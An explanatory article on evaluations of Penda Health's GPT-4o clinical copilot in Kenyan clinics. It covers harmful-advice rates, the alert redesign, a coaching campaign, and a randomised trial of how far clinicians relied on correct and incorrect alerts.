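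The reviewers considered 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. In 67 of these cases (58%), the clinician's final notes at least partly reflected the harmful advice. In 118 cases, clinicians used the tool's advice to reduce a danger in their own notes. Agweyu and colleagues put this at 22% of the cases where the tool gave beneficial advice. On these figures, clinicians followed harmful advice at more than twice the rate at which they followed beneficial advice.

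The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Good advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed something. But Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the responses with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then kept that treatment counted as following harmful advice, even if the tool had not influenced the decision.

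The review also raises doubts about an earlier safety check. Penda's quality team had examined 100 responses and found none harmful among the 99 it could score. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 3 in 10,000. If only the 2.5% with major safety concerns counted, the chance would be about 8%, so the two groups of reviewers may have applied different standards. The internal check gave Penda's leaders the confidence to expand the tool. The independent review came too late to inform that decision, because Penda advertised for independent reviewers on 30 January 2025, the day it began to roll out version 2.

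### Rebuilding the tool around the visit

Version 2 runs in the background. Whenever a clinician moves on from a section of the patient's record, the software sends the notes to the model and displays one of three signals. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the clinician can open the alert or ignore it. A red pop-up means a safety-critical concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician still makes the final decision and can acknowledge a red pop-up without changing anything.

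Penda discovered several problems by testing the tool and watching clinicians use it:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Advice came when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the clinician had explained the plan | The model checks each section as soon as the clinician leaves it |
| Acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of unfinished notes, which could set off more alerts | Acknowledging an alert no longer triggers a check |
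| Red alerts appeared for minor gaps in the patient's history | Penda set a more lenient threshold, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs |
| Clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was coming | A green tick shows that the check is complete |
| Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Engineers rewrote the software, and responses now take less than three seconds on average |

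Some alert thresholds also had to fit local practice. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool at first flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

Response speed was also one reason Penda chose GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A model that reasoned for longer might have handled difficult cases better, but its advice could have arrived after the clinician had moved on.

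### Alerts that half the clinicians never saw

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. For those without it, the tool ran in shadow mode, logging its alerts but not displaying them. This let Penda compare how often clinicians dealt with a flagged problem when they saw the alert and when they didn't.

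Penda's main measure was the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the model's final check of at least one section was still red. When a clinician changes something after a red alert, the model checks the section again, and the signal usually turns yellow or green if the change fixed the problem. A high rate can mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed.

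At the start, the "left in red" rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good, and in March began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Experienced colleagues at each clinic served as peer champions and coached clinicians weekly. Managers presented real cases in which an alert had improved care, and taught clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda also told clinicians their individual "left in red" rates and which tenth of their colleagues this put them in. Many were surprised by their position.

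The left in red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found fewer errors among those who did:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
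| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The 12.7% reduction means that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57% without it.

Korom and colleagues credit the campaign with much of the improvement. But during the first month Penda had also sped up the tool and adjusted its thresholds, and clinicians had gained experience with it, any of which could have helped. By a rough calculation, the gap between 4.3% and 12.7% also has about a 7% probability of arising by chance if the tool's effect on treatment errors never changed. The coaching and rankings went to clinicians with the tool, so some of the later difference between the groups may come from the extra attention to their work rather than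 the software.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result. It funded the study, supplied the model and selected the physicians who rated the visits, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Korom is Penda's chief medical officer. The physicians didn't know which group each visit came from, which reduces the risk of bias in the ratings but doesn't help separate the effects of the campaign, the faster software and experience.

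The campaign didn't work for everyone. A clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. At the 90th percentile, where clinicians left the most visits in red, the rate rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had generally disengaged. The clinicians may also have disagreed with the alerts or found the rankings discouraging.

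Shadow mode can also harm patients, because clinicians don't see the tool's alerts. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The hidden log contained several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, and Penda's reviewers thought that acting on them might have prevented the lapse in care. An infant also died after seeing a clinician who had the tool, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen. An organisation that uses shadow mode for urgent decisions should decide beforehand whether anyone will monitor the log and when they should intervene.

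### Calibrated trust or compliance

A target for clearing alerts can reward over-reliance on the AI. Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 red alerts in separate visits, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong. The first acts on the 90 right alerts and leaves the other ten in red. The second acts on all 100, making ten unnecessary or harmful changes. Penda's ranking would put the second clinician first, because that clinician left 0% of alerts in red, compared with 10% for the first.

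Clinicians sometimes had reason to reject an alert. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medicine down. To leave no red alerts in such cases, a clinician would have to change the treatment or reword the notes until the alert disappeared.

The left in red rate also treats alerts about different sections as equally important. In visits where the final signal about treatment was red, physicians found treatment errors 68% of the time, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. The corresponding figures for the choice of tests were 29%, 33% and 31%. Few visits ended with a red signal about tests, so the 29% figure is imprecise, but the colours seem to have had little relation to whether the clinician had chosen the right tests. A clinician with calibrated trust would therefore take a red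 alert about treatment more seriously than one about tests.

The model receives only the notes, so a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by writing more without changing the patient's care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues think this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, since clinicians had spent weeks writing notes that would satisfy a similar model.

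Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. Among those who had it, the share of visits in which the model's first check of any section was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Clinicians with the tool were therefore avoiding some problems before an alert appeared. They may have learned better medicine, or which details to include in their notes to avoid alerts. The physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the improvement was real, although the physicians, like the model, could judge only what was in the notes.

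None of this shows that trust became better calibrated, but a later trial provides separate figures for right and wrong alerts.

### A trial without added incentives

In March 2025, while the first study was still running, PATH (2025), a global health nonprofit, announced a randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda. The trial began enrolling patients on 22 April, four days after the first study ended, and continued until 16 July.

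Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the trial's results in Nature Medicine in 2026 under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with version 2 and 51 without it. The researchers added no incentives to follow its advice. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the research, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

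The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit.

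The raw and adjusted results can show opposite effects because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across the clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of the others. Suppose a tool lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3.5% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If three-quarters of the tool's patients attend the first clinic and three-quarters of the other patients attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.8% with the tool and 1.75% without it, even though the tool helped at both.

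Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Denniston, another member of the team, says that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without treatment. Better decisions may therefore have little effect on outcomes.

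A 14-day measure can also miss a benefit. NPR describes Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up within two weeks, the visit might have counted as a success. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

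Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a higher appropriateness rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so reviewers may sometimes have been rating the model's writing. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, treatment of high blood pressure or referral of malnourished children, although some comparisons involved few patients.

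### How clinicians responded to right and wrong alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians also judged 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and didn't follow the rest. Adding up the trial's counts for each type of alert shows how well clinicians told good advice from bad:

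| Physicians' rating of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected unsafe advice almost twice as often as good advice, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. But they were about as likely to follow unsafe advice in full as good advice, and they at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts (60%). With so few unsafe alerts, the true rate of over-reliance could be well above or below that figure.

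Under-reliance was far more common in absolute terms, because most of the advice was good. The physicians considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified. They approved of 180 of the 195 responses in which clinicians followed an alert fully, but only 86 of the 573 in which clinicians followed it partly and 18 of the 232 in which clinicians didn't follow it. In some of the partial responses, clinicians may have dealt with the most dangerous problem and left a minor one. The physicians also read the model's advice before judging the responses, and it may have influenced their view of what the clinicians should have done.

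These figures look better than those for version 1, when clinicians seemed more likely to follow harmful advice than beneficial advice. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the trial's physicians examined only red alerts and judged whether clinicians followed them, while the earlier reviewers looked for reductions in danger. Still, the trial's figures suggest that persuading clinicians to follow more red alerts would usually improve their decisions, as long as they kept rejecting the unsafe ones.

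### Why the two studies don't isolate the effect of incentives

Clinicians in the first study received coaching and rankings and made fewer errors. In the trial, the researchers added no incentives and found no clear benefit to patients. The studies measured different things, so this contrast doesn't show that the incentives made the difference. The first study's main result came from physicians' ratings of notes, and ratings improved in the trial as well. The first study also found no significant benefit to patients. When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

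Running the trial without added incentives also didn't undo the earlier campaign. Both studies involved just over 100 clinicians from the same company, so many people probably took part in both. Some may have kept habits they had learned from their coaches only days before. Any clinicians who had the tool in the first study but not in the trial could have applied what they had learned from it, which would make the trial's groups more alike.

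The trial also used a later release of GPT-4o and covered 16 clinics instead of 15. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, while in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Coached clinicians may have spent more time acting on alerts, or the studies may have measured visits differently.

Penda could test incentives directly by giving the tool to every clinician and randomly assigning clinics to coaching, rankings, both or neither. Physicians would judge a sample of alerts from each group to see whether rankings made clinicians accept more good advice, more bad advice or both. If about 4% of red alerts were unsafe, as in the trial, physicians would need to review about 9,500 alerts to find 100 unsafe ones in each of the four groups. Practice cases with planted errors would require far fewer alerts, though clinicians might be more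 careful with them than they are in a busy clinic.
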